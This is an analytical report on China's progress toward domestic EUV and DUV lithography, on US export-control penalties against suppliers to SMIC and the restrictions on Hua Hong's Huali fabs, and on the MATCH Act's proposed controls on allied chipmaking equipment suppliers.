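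A simplified calculation converts these figures into output. At a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, a 300-millimetre wafer needs about 21 joules of light. The calculation assumes that 0.6% of the source's power reaches the wafer after losses at the mirrors and elsewhere, and that the machine needs 10 more seconds per wafer for moving and measuring. A 600-watt source then allows about 225 wafers an hour, a 100-watt source about 80, and a 15-watt source about 15.

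Reliability makes the difference larger. If the 15-watt machine runs half the time, it makes 180 exposures a day. A process with 20 EUV layers needs 20 exposures per wafer, so that is enough for nine finished wafers a day. The 600-watt machine, running 90% of the time, can make enough exposures for about 240. Tin building up on the collecting mirror reduces both power and uptime, because it dims the light and the fab eventually has to stop the machine to clean or replace the mirror.

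Even with a bright, reliable light source, the machine cannot make chips if the layers do not line up. At a pitch of 28 nanometres, a cut can be at most 7 nanometres out of place, compared with 10 at a 40-nanometre pitch. The machine has to stay within that margin everywhere on the wafer, on every layer, while the stage accelerates and the mirrors warm up. A first chip would therefore be a real achievement, but it would be little help in predicting when production could start.

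### How long ASML took, and whether China could be faster

ASML had a working EUV prototype in 2001 and began installing machines at research partners such as imec in 2006. According to heise online, Samsung and TSMC did not use EUV in commercial production until 2018 and 2019, and ASML almost ran out of money in the meantime. If China also took 18 years to go from prototype to commercial production, it would reach production in 2043.

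In *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, Low, Turner and Dean (2026) use ASML's history to estimate an earlier date. They add 12 to 14 years to the 2025 date of the Shenzhen prototype, which puts large-scale commercial use in 2037 to 2039. They treat this estimate as a starting point to adjust for China's circumstances. It depends heavily on which of ASML's early machines the Shenzhen prototype resembles. According to Tom's Hardware, the prototype had not exposed any wafers by mid-2026, so it was probably closer to ASML's 2001 prototype than to its 2006 machines.

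China might move faster than ASML because it already knows what works. ASML tried xenon as the fuel for its light source before settling on tin, and China can skip that step. Much of the research is also public. ASML's suppliers had to decide whether EUV would ever pay off, whereas Chinese suppliers have state money and guaranteed demand. Low and colleagues add that AI could speed up the software and simulation work, although the need for physical experiments would still slow much of the other work.

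But ASML had help that China lacks. TSMC's engineers worked so closely with ASML's that the TSMC manager in charge of EUV called them "one team". Zeiss and Trumpf already led the world in optics and lasers. Chinese fabs have less experience, so they may find it harder to tell whether a bad wafer comes from the scanner or from another step. Export controls also limit the other machines they need for testing at 5 nanometres and below. According to Low and colleagues, Chinese companies supply less than 1% of the light-sensitive coatings even for older DUV lithography.

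Engineers who know that tin works as the fuel for an EUV light source can skip years of research on other fuels. They gain much less from knowing that Zeiss can polish a mirror to the required smoothness, because the difficulty is in doing it. A first working chip by about 2030 therefore seems possible, but volume production by then seems very unlikely.

Other forecasts from autumn 2026 are also cautious. UBS, a Swiss bank, thinks China is unlikely to develop EUV machines within ten years, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Jo (2026) interviews Korean specialists who doubt that China will have a viable machine in that time. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that China announces prototypes partly to persuade the United States and its allies to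 relax their controls. That motive may explain Langdao Silex's public demonstration, but it fits less well with a project whose staff use false names.

ASML and Zeiss, which would both lose business to a Chinese rival, give similar figures. In November 2026 Fouquet said that China was 10 to 15 years behind in advanced chips because it had no EUV machines (快科技's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026)). A senior Zeiss manager put the gap in chipmaking equipment at about 15 years, according to *EUV-Lithografie-Technologie* (2026). Fouquet has also used the gap to argue for selling older machines to China. China could take more or less than 15 years to close a 15-year gap, since a follower may move faster but ASML is still improving its machines.

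China may not need to match ASML, because its fabs cannot buy EUV machines from abroad and might accept a domestic one that is slow, unreliable and expensive to run.

### What former ASML engineers can and cannot bring

Reuters' sources said copying ASML's technology would have been nearly impossible without its former engineers. This is plausible, since much of the difficulty lies in making the parts work together, which ASML does itself. A former ASML engineer may know which measurement to trust when two conflict, in what order to calibrate the subsystems, and which faults took the company a year to find.

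However, no single recruit knows the whole machine. Fouquet told Nikkei Asia that people who worked on the light source mostly have no idea how the optics work. A recruit's value therefore depends on their specialism. Former ASML staff can probably help most with the light source, because ASML owns Cymer and develops the source itself.

Reuters describes the best-known recruit, Lin Nan, as ASML's former head of light source technology and reports that his team at a Shanghai optics institute filed eight patents on EUV sources in 18 months. Tom's Hardware calls him a professor at Beihang University and reports that his design turns 3.42% of the laser's energy into usable EUV light, while a commercial source needs about 5.5%. With the same laser, his source would produce about 62% as much light as a commercial one. Neither outlet places him in the Shenzhen laboratory.

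Former ASML engineers could help less with the mirrors, because ASML buys them from Zeiss. An engineer could tell the Changchun institute how smooth a mirror must be and recognise the distortion that a bad one causes, but the institute would still lack Zeiss's polishing and measuring equipment and staff who have used it for decades. Zeiss told Nikkei Asia that the optical system for ASML's newest model has about 65,000 parts and takes a year to produce. ASML owns almost a quarter of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes the system, and the subsidiary works only with ASML.

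This division of knowledge fits the reported state of the prototype, which produces light but lags behind ASML's machines largely because of its optics. The prototype could also be in this state because the project started with the easier part, so this is only weak evidence of what the recruits contributed. China could try to hire people from Zeiss too. A source cited by Nikkei Asia said Huawei has recruited optics and simulation experts for its research institutes in Germany, but Nikkei Asia does not report where they worked before.

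Salvaged parts can fill some gaps in a prototype but are a poor basis for production. A team can test the rest of its machine once it finds one suitable component, but to build 50 machines it needs 50 such components in good condition, plus spares.

### Confidentiality agreements and export law

ASML told Reuters that it cannot control where former employees work, though confidentiality clauses still bind them. European privacy law limits how far the company can track them after they leave. For a lawsuit to succeed, ASML would have to identify who had gone to Shenzhen, which the aliases make difficult. It would also have to show that they had disclosed its secrets and not just used their general skill, and then enforce the judgment in China. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had taken legal action against former ASML staff in China's lithography programme.

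Winning in court may not help much either. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer it had accused of stealing trade secrets. But the engineer filed for bankruptcy and is still active in Beijing, backed by the Chinese state, according to court documents cited by Reuters.

Shah and colleagues report that the Dutch foreign ministry told Reuters that "equipment, components and technology" on its control lists all need an export licence. Someone who emailed a controlled ASML drawing from Veldhoven to Shenzhen would therefore need one. A licensing system is much harder to apply to a retired engineer who travels there without technical documents and, months later, tells colleagues why their mirror keeps clouding over.

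American law may apply to more of this know-how than it did to Samsung's DRAM process. Cymer is a Californian company, so some of the light source technology is American and remains subject to US regulations abroad. Two people also told Reuters that China had given passports to some recruits who were naturalised citizens of other countries and let them keep both nationalities. Any Americans among them remain US persons under US law. Enforcing the rules would still require evidence from inside a secret Chinese laboratory, or a suspect who leaves China.

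Prevention is probably more useful. ASML lets only selected employees see EUV information, and the Dutch government is developing rules that would require research institutions to screen staff who work with sensitive technology. These measures can limit what people know when they leave. But ASML can't build EUV machines without people who understand them, and those people will eventually retire.

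### China's own DUV machines

Progress in DUV lithography may be a better sign of China's chances in EUV than a brighter light source. If 80% of ASML's EUV machine came from its earlier products, as Fouquet says, a company that cannot yet build a good immersion scanner lacks much of what it needs to build an EUV machine.

SMEE (Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment), founded in 2002, is the oldest Chinese scanner maker. Its machines have sold mainly for chip packaging. Even in the simplest category of lithography, which makes older chips, it has only 4% of the world market, according to CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*. An executive at another Chinese toolmaker told Nikkei Asia that a client's SMEE machine still did not work properly after a year.

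In December 2025 SMEE won a government contract for a scanner that can align layers to within 15 nanometres. ASML's best immersion machines align them to within 2.5 nanometres, according to Tom's Hardware. SMEE's scanner is not meant for advanced chips, but the difference suggests the company was still far behind ASML. SMEE has also been developing an immersion scanner for 28-nanometre chips, which was reportedly in the last stage of customer testing in 2026.

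Yuliangsheng, founded in Shanghai in 2022, seems to be moving faster. It is an affiliate of SiCarrier, a toolmaker with reported ties to Huawei, although Huawei denies any affiliation. SMIC began testing Yuliangsheng's immersion scanner in 2025, aiming to use it for 7-nanometre chips through multi-patterning. The scanner's design resembles that of a 2008 ASML model. TrendForce noted that new DUV machines typically need at least a year of adjustment before they are stable enough for production.

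In July 2026 one unnamed source told Reuters that mass production of Chinese immersion scanners had begun at Aishengna, a state-owned company that had taken in teams from both SMEE and Yuliangsheng. The planned output was small for mass production, at about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027 (Potkin, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*). ASML delivers about 130 immersion machines a year. In September the Financial Times reported a target of 12 machines by the end of 2026, but attributed it to Yuliangsheng (TrendForce, *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026*, 2026). Aishengna and Yuliangsheng share an address, so the two reports may well describe the same programme, and adding their figures could count some machines twice.

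Huawei is paying for much of the supply chain and persuading fabs to try the resulting equipment. An analyst quoted in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) compares Huawei's role to project management. Huawei's involvement addresses a long-standing problem. Toolmakers need data from working fabs to improve their scanners, but fabs have preferred ASML's machines because they give better yields. SMIC has bought Yuliangsheng machines and is testing them on simpler chips, but it still relies on ASML for production.

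Optics are again the weak point. Yuliangsheng's machine reportedly contains projection lenses from Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Industry sources think the lenses could have come from the second-hand market. If so, each new Chinese scanner may use up the lens of an old ASML one. Taking lenses from scanners already in China would add few scanners, if any, to the country's total, and buying lenses abroad would leave production dependent on the scanners other fabs scrap. Huawei has invested in Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, a Chinese optics maker, to fill this gap.

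Forecasts for Chinese DUV machines differ widely, partly because they are for different milestones. UBS expects China to produce immersion scanners in high volume within two to five years. Low and colleagues expect fabs to reach large-scale commercial production of 7-nanometre chips with these machines in the mid-2030s. They advise paying little attention to announcements and watching how many Chinese scanners SMIC puts into its production lines.

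## Suppliers to SMIC and Hua Hong: enforcing controls factory by factory

SMIC and its domestic rivals need imported scanners and other machines until Chinese ones are ready for production. These companies make both older and advanced chips, and American rules treat the two kinds of production differently. A supplier may therefore need a licence to ship an etching machine to one building but not to the building next door, although the machine would work in either. In 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) penalised several companies that had supplied SMIC without licences. It also reportedly told American toolmakers to halt some shipments to Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry group.

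### Two SMIC buildings and a bridge

SMIC has been on the Entity List since December 2020, but the list names particular companies within the group. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* records that Applied kept supplying SMIC affiliates not on the list.

Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) reported in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* that a bridge joins two SMIC fabs and that an automated overhead track can carry wafers across it. One fab was on the Entity List and worked on advanced chips, while the other could import most foreign machines because it officially made only older chips.

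Fabs already move each wafer between machines hundreds of times on overhead tracks. A bridge extends those tracks, so a machine in the second building becomes one more stop. A truck could also carry the wafers, but some steps have to follow each other within hours, before a fresh surface reacts with the air.

Suppose the restricted building has enough ion implanters for 10,000 wafers a month and enough of everything else for 15,000. On its own it can make only 10,000, but if it sends a third of its wafers across the bridge for implantation, it can make 15,000 without installing a new machine. Licensing the buildings separately would then fail to hold down the restricted building's output as intended.

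Patel and colleagues, who favour tighter controls, infer from the site's layout and SMIC's obvious incentive that the company shares machines. They ask whether readers really believe that nothing crosses the bridge. The question is fair, but it is not evidence of a shipment. SMIC's wafer-tracking records would show whether it shares machines, but American officials are unlikely to see them.

Five weeks after that report, BIS introduced its red flag for connected buildings, which a supplier can clear only with an advisory opinion from the bureau, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS further targets China's ability to produce advanced semiconductors* (2024). BIS also tightened its licensing policy for SMIC. It now presumes denial for all items under US jurisdiction except those for making 200-millimetre wafers at a 200-millimetre plant, which it reviews case by case, according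 to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024). Wafer size is much easier to check than process node. Advanced fabs use 300-millimetre wafers, and most machines built for 200-millimetre wafers cannot handle them.

The rule on connected buildings does not cover separate buildings nearby. Patel and colleagues describe an unlisted start-up, Pengjin, that was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, an advanced chipmaker on the Entity List. They also note that a buyer can take delivery at a warehouse and move the machine later. They conclude that officials should assume any machine in China can end up in any Chinese fab. Acting on that assumption would restrict sales to plants that really do make ordinary chips for cars and appliances.

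Even a single building can change category without changing what it makes. According to Patel and colleagues, CXMT's DRAM fell under the October 2022 controls but no longer did a year later, because BIS changed how it calculated half-pitch.

### Applied Materials' route through South Korea

Applied Materials builds ion implanters in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and until September 2020 it could ship them to SMIC without a licence. Between 2016 and 2020, SMIC bought 180 machines of various kinds from Applied for about $1.4 billion. In spring 2020, expecting new restrictions, Applied's trade staff began planning what the company called a "dual-build" process. Workers in Gloucester would start building each implanter, then send the half-built modules and the remaining parts to Applied's South Korean subsidiary. Staff there would finish the machine, test it and ship it to SMIC.

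On 25 September 2020, BIS sent Applied an is-informed letter that required licences for implanters and certain other items going to SMIC. The next day a manager told employees to go into "hyper drive" on the Korean plan. The company also sought licences, but it worried that SMIC would turn to foreign competitors while the applications were pending. It estimated that its implanter sales to SMIC were worth $112 million to $150 million a year and that losing all of SMIC's business would cost it more than $1 billion a year. SMIC was also in a hurry, and told Applied that implanters were the bottleneck in expanding its northern subsidiary.

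Applied completed 54 shipments between 23 March 2021 and 3 June 2022. BIS charged it with two further attempts, in November 2020 and July 2022, which brought the total value to about $126.25 million. The order's schedule lists where each completed shipment went:

| SMIC subsidiary | Implanters | Value |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC North | 29 | $63.3 million |
| SMIC Shenzhen | 10 | $22.2 million |
| SMIC South | 8 | $19.5 million |
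| SMIC Tianjin | 5 | $10.0 million |
| SMIC Shanghai | 1 | $2.0 million |
| SMIC Beijing | 1 | $1.4 million |

SMIC South runs the group's most advanced fabs, so about a sixth of the equipment by value went to the fabs that most worried Washington. The order does not state the process node at any of these sites. BIS did not need to prove it, because all six subsidiaries were on the Entity List and supplying them required a license whatever they made.

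Applied argued that the work done in South Korea had made the implanters foreign products. Its staff relied on the "substantial transformation" test and gave much weight to the hours of labour done in Korea, but that test belongs to customs law and does not appear in the export regulations. The regulations do generally exempt a foreign-made product if controlled American content is no more than 25% of it. BIS found that this exemption did not apply, because production had started in Massachusetts to fill SMIC's orders and nearly all the parts came from there, including those that Applied had bought abroad. The implanters were therefore still American when they left Korea, and Applied had re-exported them to a listed company without a licence.

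A more thorough move abroad might have been legal at the time. Patel and colleagues wrote in October 2024 that Lam could lawfully sell advanced Chinese fabs an etching chamber made in Malaysia, as long as no Americans took part, but could not ship the same chamber from the United States. The legality of a sale could therefore depend on where the parts came from, even if the customer got the same machine. The rules of December 2024 now cover many such machines.

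The law caps the penalty for each violation at $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Every implanter was worth more than $1 million, so the cap was always twice the transaction value. With the fixed sum alone, the cap for 56 violations would have been about $21 million. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed a penalty of $252,500,300 and confirmed in its announcement that this was the legal maximum. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, describes the penalty as the agency's second-largest ever.

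Applied admitted the conduct. It must audit its exports of chipmaking equipment to China for 2026 and 2027, and it could lose its export privileges for three years if it fails to pay or to finish the audits. The penalty was about 1% of its 2022 revenue, and roughly a quarter of what it had feared losing each year if SMIC bought elsewhere. BIS issued the order in February 2026, almost five years after the first shipment, and did not require the machines' return.

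### Exyte's flowmeters

Exyte is a German company that designs and builds chip factories, among other plants. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH*, Exyte's Shanghai subsidiary arranged for Chinese distributors to supply 884 items to SMIC Beijing, which was building a fab. The 13 transactions, made between 8 March 2021 and 24 March 2022, totalled $2.85 million. The goods included 450 flowmeters at about $500 each, 75 larger ones for exhaust stacks, 352 pressure transmitters and a programmable controller. The other six items, which protect equipment from dips in the mains voltage, accounted for $1.68 million of the total.

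These products came from suppliers inside China, and none was on the Commerce Control List. But SMIC Beijing was on the Entity List, so anyone supplying it with goods under US jurisdiction needed a licence, even for a sale between two Chinese companies. BIS charged Exyte with causing, aiding or abetting 13 unlicensed transfers. The subsidiary knew who the customer was but did not realise that US law covered such sales.

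Exyte agreed to pay $1.5 million. BIS did not publish its calculation, but the same legal formula gives a maximum of about $8.4 million, because the fixed sum was greater than twice the value in ten of the 13 transactions. Exyte paid about 18% of its maximum, while Applied paid 100%. According to the settlement, Exyte reported the sales itself and had improved its compliance programme, which probably explains much of the difference. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke emphasises that BIS fined Exyte despite its disclosure and the low sensitivity of the goods.

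Coastal PVA Technology, a Californian company, makes soft brushes for cleaning wafers. Between May 2021 and May 2024 it sold $400,088 of brushes and related products to two SMIC subsidiaries on the Entity List, mostly through distributors, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS settles with semiconductor equipment manufacturer* (2026). BIS imposed a $1.7 million penalty and suspended at least part of it.

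### Goods and know-how in the penalty cases

The Applied and Exyte orders penalise the companies for supplying equipment, not for transferring know-how. Applied's implanters came with operating software, but BIS did not charge the company with giving SMIC a process recipe or advice on improving yield. Some know-how probably passed to SMIC anyway when engineers installed and calibrated the machines. The order does not identify who did this work.

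Exyte mainly sells know-how. It advises clients on a factory's layout and engineering and then manages the construction. The order does not describe what services it sold to SMIC. BIS could penalise the company over a $500 American flowmeter, but it probably had no authority over a German engineer's advice on where to install it, because using German expertise to install an American part does not make that expertise American technology.

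Future cases may be harder to detect. The export-control lawyer Fisher-Owens told Kharon that exporters used to be able to require Chinese distributors to name their final customers. In 2026 Beijing told Chinese businesses to ignore American sanctions on certain oil refineries. Fisher-Owens expects this to make distributors less open, although some will still cooperate to keep their foreign suppliers.

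### Huali's 7-nanometre line

Hua Hong was harder to restrict than SMIC because neither it nor its subsidiary Huali was under trade sanctions in April 2026, according to *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026) from FDD, a Washington institute that wants stronger controls. For most machines, American suppliers therefore needed a licence only under the rule on advanced production.

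A Hua Hong subsidiary had planned a 14-nanometre process, but after the October 2022 rules an analyst at the consultancy Omdia said it would not go ahead, because of the risks and a lack of tools (South China Morning Post, *Hua Hong Semiconductor gets state backing for US$6.7 billion wafer fab*). Yet by 2025 Huali was reportedly developing its 7-nanometre process at Fab 6 in Shanghai. If both accounts are right, tools had become easier to get or the risk had become worth taking.

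Huali may be using some Chinese equipment. A source told Reuters that domestic toolmakers were supporting the work, including SiCarrier, which had tested its equipment at a facility in Shenzhen in 2025, as Dawn reported. SiCarrier makes deposition, etching and measurement tools. The United States put it on the Entity List in December 2024, which limits what it can buy from foreign suppliers but not what it can sell to Huali. Reuters could not establish which companies supplied the main machines on the line, so SiCarrier's share is unknown. Test results from a working fab would be valuable to SiCarrier even if Huali made most of its wafers on imported tools.

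Huali planned capacity for a few thousand 7-nanometre wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to two of Reuters' sources. Another said Biren, a Chinese AI chip designer, was using the line to make prototypes. Biren had lost access to TSMC after Washington blacklisted it in 2023. Huawei also planned to move part of its AI chip production from SMIC to Hua Hong, according to people cited by The Standard.

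A line making a few thousand wafers a month would be small but not trivial. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 90 AI chips of 600 square millimetres each. At 3,000 wafers a month, a 20% yield would give about 54,000 working chips a month, and a 50% yield about 135,000. The line's importance depends heavily on its yield, which Reuters also could not determine.

### The letters of April 2026

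In late April 2026 the Commerce Department sent is-informed letters to at least a handful of suppliers, two unnamed people told Reuters. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA were believed to be among them. The letters restricted certain tools and other materials for two Huali sites, Fab 6 and Fab 8a. Fab 8a does not appear on Huali's website and was believed to be under construction. The department declined to comment.

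American rules already required a licence for items that a supplier knew would support advanced production at Fab 6. But Huali's website described the plant as a 28/22-nanometre fab, which is above the threshold, so a supplier might have argued that it did not know. A company that had received a letter could not make that argument. The letters also let officials act before the plant made a 7-nanometre chip, whereas the SMIC penalties came years after the machines had arrived.

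One of the two sources thought the suppliers could lose billions of dollars in sales, especially if they were supplying a plant under construction or retooling for more advanced chips. McGuire welcomed the letters but said they would have no effect unless they also covered shipments from the toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries. Applied's shipments through Korea show why he was worried, although BIS now has a stronger claim to jurisdiction over machines finished abroad.

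Applied recognised in internal documents from 2020 and 2021 that foreign competitors could quickly replace most of what it sold to SMIC. Toolmakers often make this claim when they lobby against controls, but Applied had less reason to exaggerate in documents it used to plan its own business. The documents suggest that letters sent only to American companies would cause Huali some delay and expense but not stop it, at least where Japanese or Chinese machines can do the same job.

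Hua Hong's business as a whole has kept growing. In September 2026, the group's listed company, Hua Hong Grace, completed the share issue to buy 97.5% of Huali Microelectronics (Chen, 2026, *Hua Hong Grace completes Huali Micoelectronics acquisition, state parent raises stake*). It then announced record third-quarter revenue and a 147.1% rise in profit (Li, 2026, *Hua Hong Grace eyes silicon photonics expansion*). These results are poor evidence of whether the letters worked, because the company earns its money mainly from older chips and losing a machine in April would reduce future capacity more than current sales.

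As of early December, there was no public evidence that Huali had reached its planned capacity or shipped a commercial 7-nanometre chip. Washington had not published the restrictions as a rule either. It turned its 2022 letters to the same three toolmakers into general rules, but the Trump administration has not always done this with such letters.

### How knowledge could reach Huali

Huali would not need foreign know-how if it could get SMIC's process. SMIC was already selling a 7-nanometre-class chip by 2022, and heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* calls it plausible that Hua Hong is adopting the same process. This is a guess, and SMIC has an obvious reason to withhold the process from a competitor that may take some of Huawei's orders.

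As a customer of SMIC, Huawei would still know the design rules for its own chips, how they performed and which parts of the circuit failed most often. It could pass this on to Huali's engineers, who would then know what to aim for, but not the settings for each machine. Former SMIC staff could supply more of those settings.

A shared laboratory is another possible route. A copy of Wikipedia's article *Hua Hong Semiconductor* describes a research centre next to Hua Hong and SMIC fabs in Shanghai, where companies, universities and institutes work on 7- to 5-nanometre processes. The article is a weak source. Research from the centre would also need a lot of adjustment before a fab could use it, as imec's 14-nanometre work did at SMIC.

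Chinese toolmakers can also learn from foreign machines already installed. Patel and colleagues report that fabs often set up a Chinese tool beside a foreign one and run the same experiments on both. If the foreign machine deposits a film that varies by 1% across the wafer and the Chinese one's varies by 3%, the engineers can change one setting at a time to close the gap. They learn what the machine should achieve and which adjustments help, but not how to make a pump or valve that lasts as long as the original. A company such as SiCarrier could then take those lessons to its next customer.

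American law formally covers some of these exchanges. If SMIC gave Huali controlled American technology for advanced production, the transfer could need a licence even if it took place entirely within China, as the sale of Exyte's flowmeters did. However, a process that SMIC's own engineers developed in Shanghai is generally not American technology. BIS would also have to find out about a conversation between two Chinese engineers who have no reason to report it. Trade-secret law would help only if SMIC objected and a Chinese court took its side. Licensing can therefore do very little to control know-how once several Chinese companies have it.

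### What Fab 6 still has to import

Huali has less freedom with equipment, but its first 7-nanometre line may need few new scanners. Suppose each wafer needs 40 immersion exposures, and a scanner makes 200 exposures an hour and runs 80% of the time. Each scanner could then make about 117,000 exposures a month, enough for 2,900 wafers. One or two scanners would be enough for the planned initial output, and a fab that makes 28-nanometre chips already has immersion scanners. Huali could reassign some of them if they align layers accurately enough for multi-patterning. At 30,000 wafers a month, the line would need ten or more. A ban on new machines would therefore limit the line's expansion much more than its initial production.

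The scanners would still need foreign parts and regular calibration, at least until Chinese scanners are reliable enough to replace them. Light-sensitive coatings are a more immediate problem, because fabs use them up every day and Chinese companies make hardly any of the ones used in DUV lithography.

Judging by the goods in the SMIC cases, a fab's other imports range from implanters to cleaning brushes. Most are probably easier to replace than a scanner, but any replacement can change the process. A brush that leaves slightly more particles on the wafer, for example, may lower yield for weeks before anyone identifies the cause.

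Many of the items that are hardest to replace come from the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies did not have to follow the April letters. Unless the Dutch and Japanese governments also restrict supplies to Fab 6, Huali can probably keep its first line running without American help.

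## The MATCH Act: a proposal to bind allied equipment suppliers

The is-informed letters about Huali's Fab 6 did not bind Dutch or Japanese suppliers. A bill in the US Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would give the Dutch and Japanese governments a deadline to adopt controls as strict as the American ones. If either government missed the deadline, the United States would apply its own rules to that country's companies. In early December 2026 congressional negotiators added a version of the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill. By 9 December neither the House nor the Senate had voted on that text.

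### Which machines and which factories

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced the House bill on 2 April 2026, according to FDD Action (2026), the advocacy affiliate of the think tank FDD. The bill, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), would ban certain machines from almost all of China and ban nearly all supplies to certain factories.

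The machine ban would cover every DUV immersion scanner, however accurately it aligns layers. It would also cover tools for making through-silicon vias, cobalt deposition equipment, and cryogenic etchers, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures. Officials would add any other machine or part unless China makes it in high volume and to the market leader's standard. The Senate's version sets that volume at 75% of demand in China and the other targeted countries. Chinese toolmakers supply only a small part of their home market, so most kinds of advanced machine would probably be added. Existing fabs in China that stay foreign-owned, such as Samsung's in Xi'an, would be exempt, but a plant that Samsung built later would not.

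The factory ban would apply to Chinese-owned fabs that make advanced chips. It would also apply to every site belonging to SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei or Hua Hong, whatever the site makes, so a supplier to SMIC would no longer need to work out which of its sites make advanced chips. The ban would also cover Chinese toolmakers and any company with a joint venture, technology transfer or collaboration agreement with any of these companies. Read literally, that could include Samsung if its reported patent deal with YMTC counts as such an agreement, though the drafters probably did not intend this.

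To reach foreign suppliers, the bill defines very broadly which products the United States can regulate. The definition includes any foreign product that contains any controlled American content or a chip presumably made using American technology. Every modern scanner contains such chips. Suppliers would lose the protection of the 25% threshold, on which Applied Materials tried to rely, and of the exemption for machines shipped from 33 allied countries.

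### Parts, servicing and advice

The bill's definition of servicing covers much of the know-how that field engineers pass on. It lists installation, repair, calibration, software updates, training, troubleshooting, "process adjustments" and the transfer of best practices for maintenance, whether provided in person or remotely. A phone call about an etching machine's settings would therefore count. The current US-persons rule does not make clear when general advice becomes a restricted service.

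The service restriction depends on a machine's location, regardless of when it was sold, so it would also cover scanners that Chinese fabs bought years ago. The fabs would then have to run those scanners without the makers' help.

The bill would cut Chinese toolmakers off from foreign lenses, lasers and other parts, which allied governments mostly still let them buy. It would also let American officials restrict the use of essential components already under US jurisdiction. The light sources that Cymer makes in California for ASML's scanners are an obvious candidate.

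### The deadline for allies

Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, officials would have to list the machines and factories it covers. They would start negotiating with allied governments at once. After 150 days they would have to certify to Congress that every supplier country had adopted equivalent controls, or name those that had not. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps. Once the deadline passed, the United States would impose its own controls on exports from the countries it had named. It could lift them for a country that later complied.

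The US Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), introduced on 13 April, has the same deadline but treats each country separately. Before acting against a country, officials would have to certify that they had exhausted diplomacy and that further delay would materially harm national security. Treating countries separately also fixes an oddity in the House bill, under which everyone would need an American licence to service equipment if a single country held out, including engineers from countries that had complied.

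Any grace period gives Chinese fabs time to stockpile, a risk noted in both bills. At the 2024 rate of 90 immersion scanners a year, China would buy about 37 more in 150 days and about 59 in 240. The makers would still have to stop servicing those machines once the restrictions began, which makes stockpiling less attractive.

### From the April bills to the defence bill

Baumgartner soon offered a softer text, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

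| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | Softer House text, late April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| Policy allies must adopt on supplies to covered fabs | Denial | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at covered fabs | Licence required, and denied | Licence required, and denied | Licence required |
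| Companies covered whatever they make | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong, Chinese toolmakers, and partners of any of these | The same | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC where US controls already apply, and Chinese toolmakers |
| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years |

The softer text is ambiguous about servicing. Its main clause requires a licence but does not require officials to refuse it. However, officials would also have to certify each year that they review service applications "under the same standard", which could mean the presumption of denial that applies to exports. Although the softer text no longer names Hua Hong, it would still cover the company's Fab 6 if that plant makes 7-nanometre chips. The factory ban would not apply to Hua Hong's older fabs.

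In June, Baumgartner proposed adding similar language, with the same 240-day period and 60-day extension, to the House defence bill (US House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The House passed the bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). That month, senators put the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips into a package of changes to the Senate's version of the bill, according to a newsletter reproduced by Senator Banks's office (2026).

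On 3 December, Senate banking committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the three bills to the final text, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The MATCH Act's place in the text was still in doubt on the morning of 8 December. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considered the act too broad and thought it might have to wait until the new year.

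Later that day a senior House Republican released the negotiated defence bill, which included the MATCH Act. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote that week. McGuire told them that negotiators had softened the original act, but that the new version would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can buy now. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, adds that the text presses allies to stop servicing tools at Chinese fabs. The House Rules Committee was due to consider the bill on 9 December, before final votes in both chambers.

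Neither report gives the deadline for allies in the December text. In late November, Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026) still gave the deadline as 150 days, as in the April bills, but a softened text may well allow more time.

### A repair at a SMIC fab

Suppose ASML sends a Dutch engineer to repair an older immersion scanner at a SMIC fab that makes 28-nanometre chips. The engineer brings only Dutch parts, manuals and software, which have too little American content for current US rules to cover them.

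Today the engineer can probably do the job without an American licence. The US-persons rule does not apply to a Dutch citizen working for ASML. The Entity List restricts the supply of goods, software and technology under US jurisdiction to SMIC, but not a Dutch engineer's labour. The Dutch government could still require a licence for a controlled part or drawing.

The answer would change if the repair needed even one American part. If the laser has failed and the replacement comes from Cymer in California, ASML needs a US licence to supply it to a listed SMIC company. If a Cymer specialist diagnoses the fault by video link, that advice may count as American technology and also need a licence.

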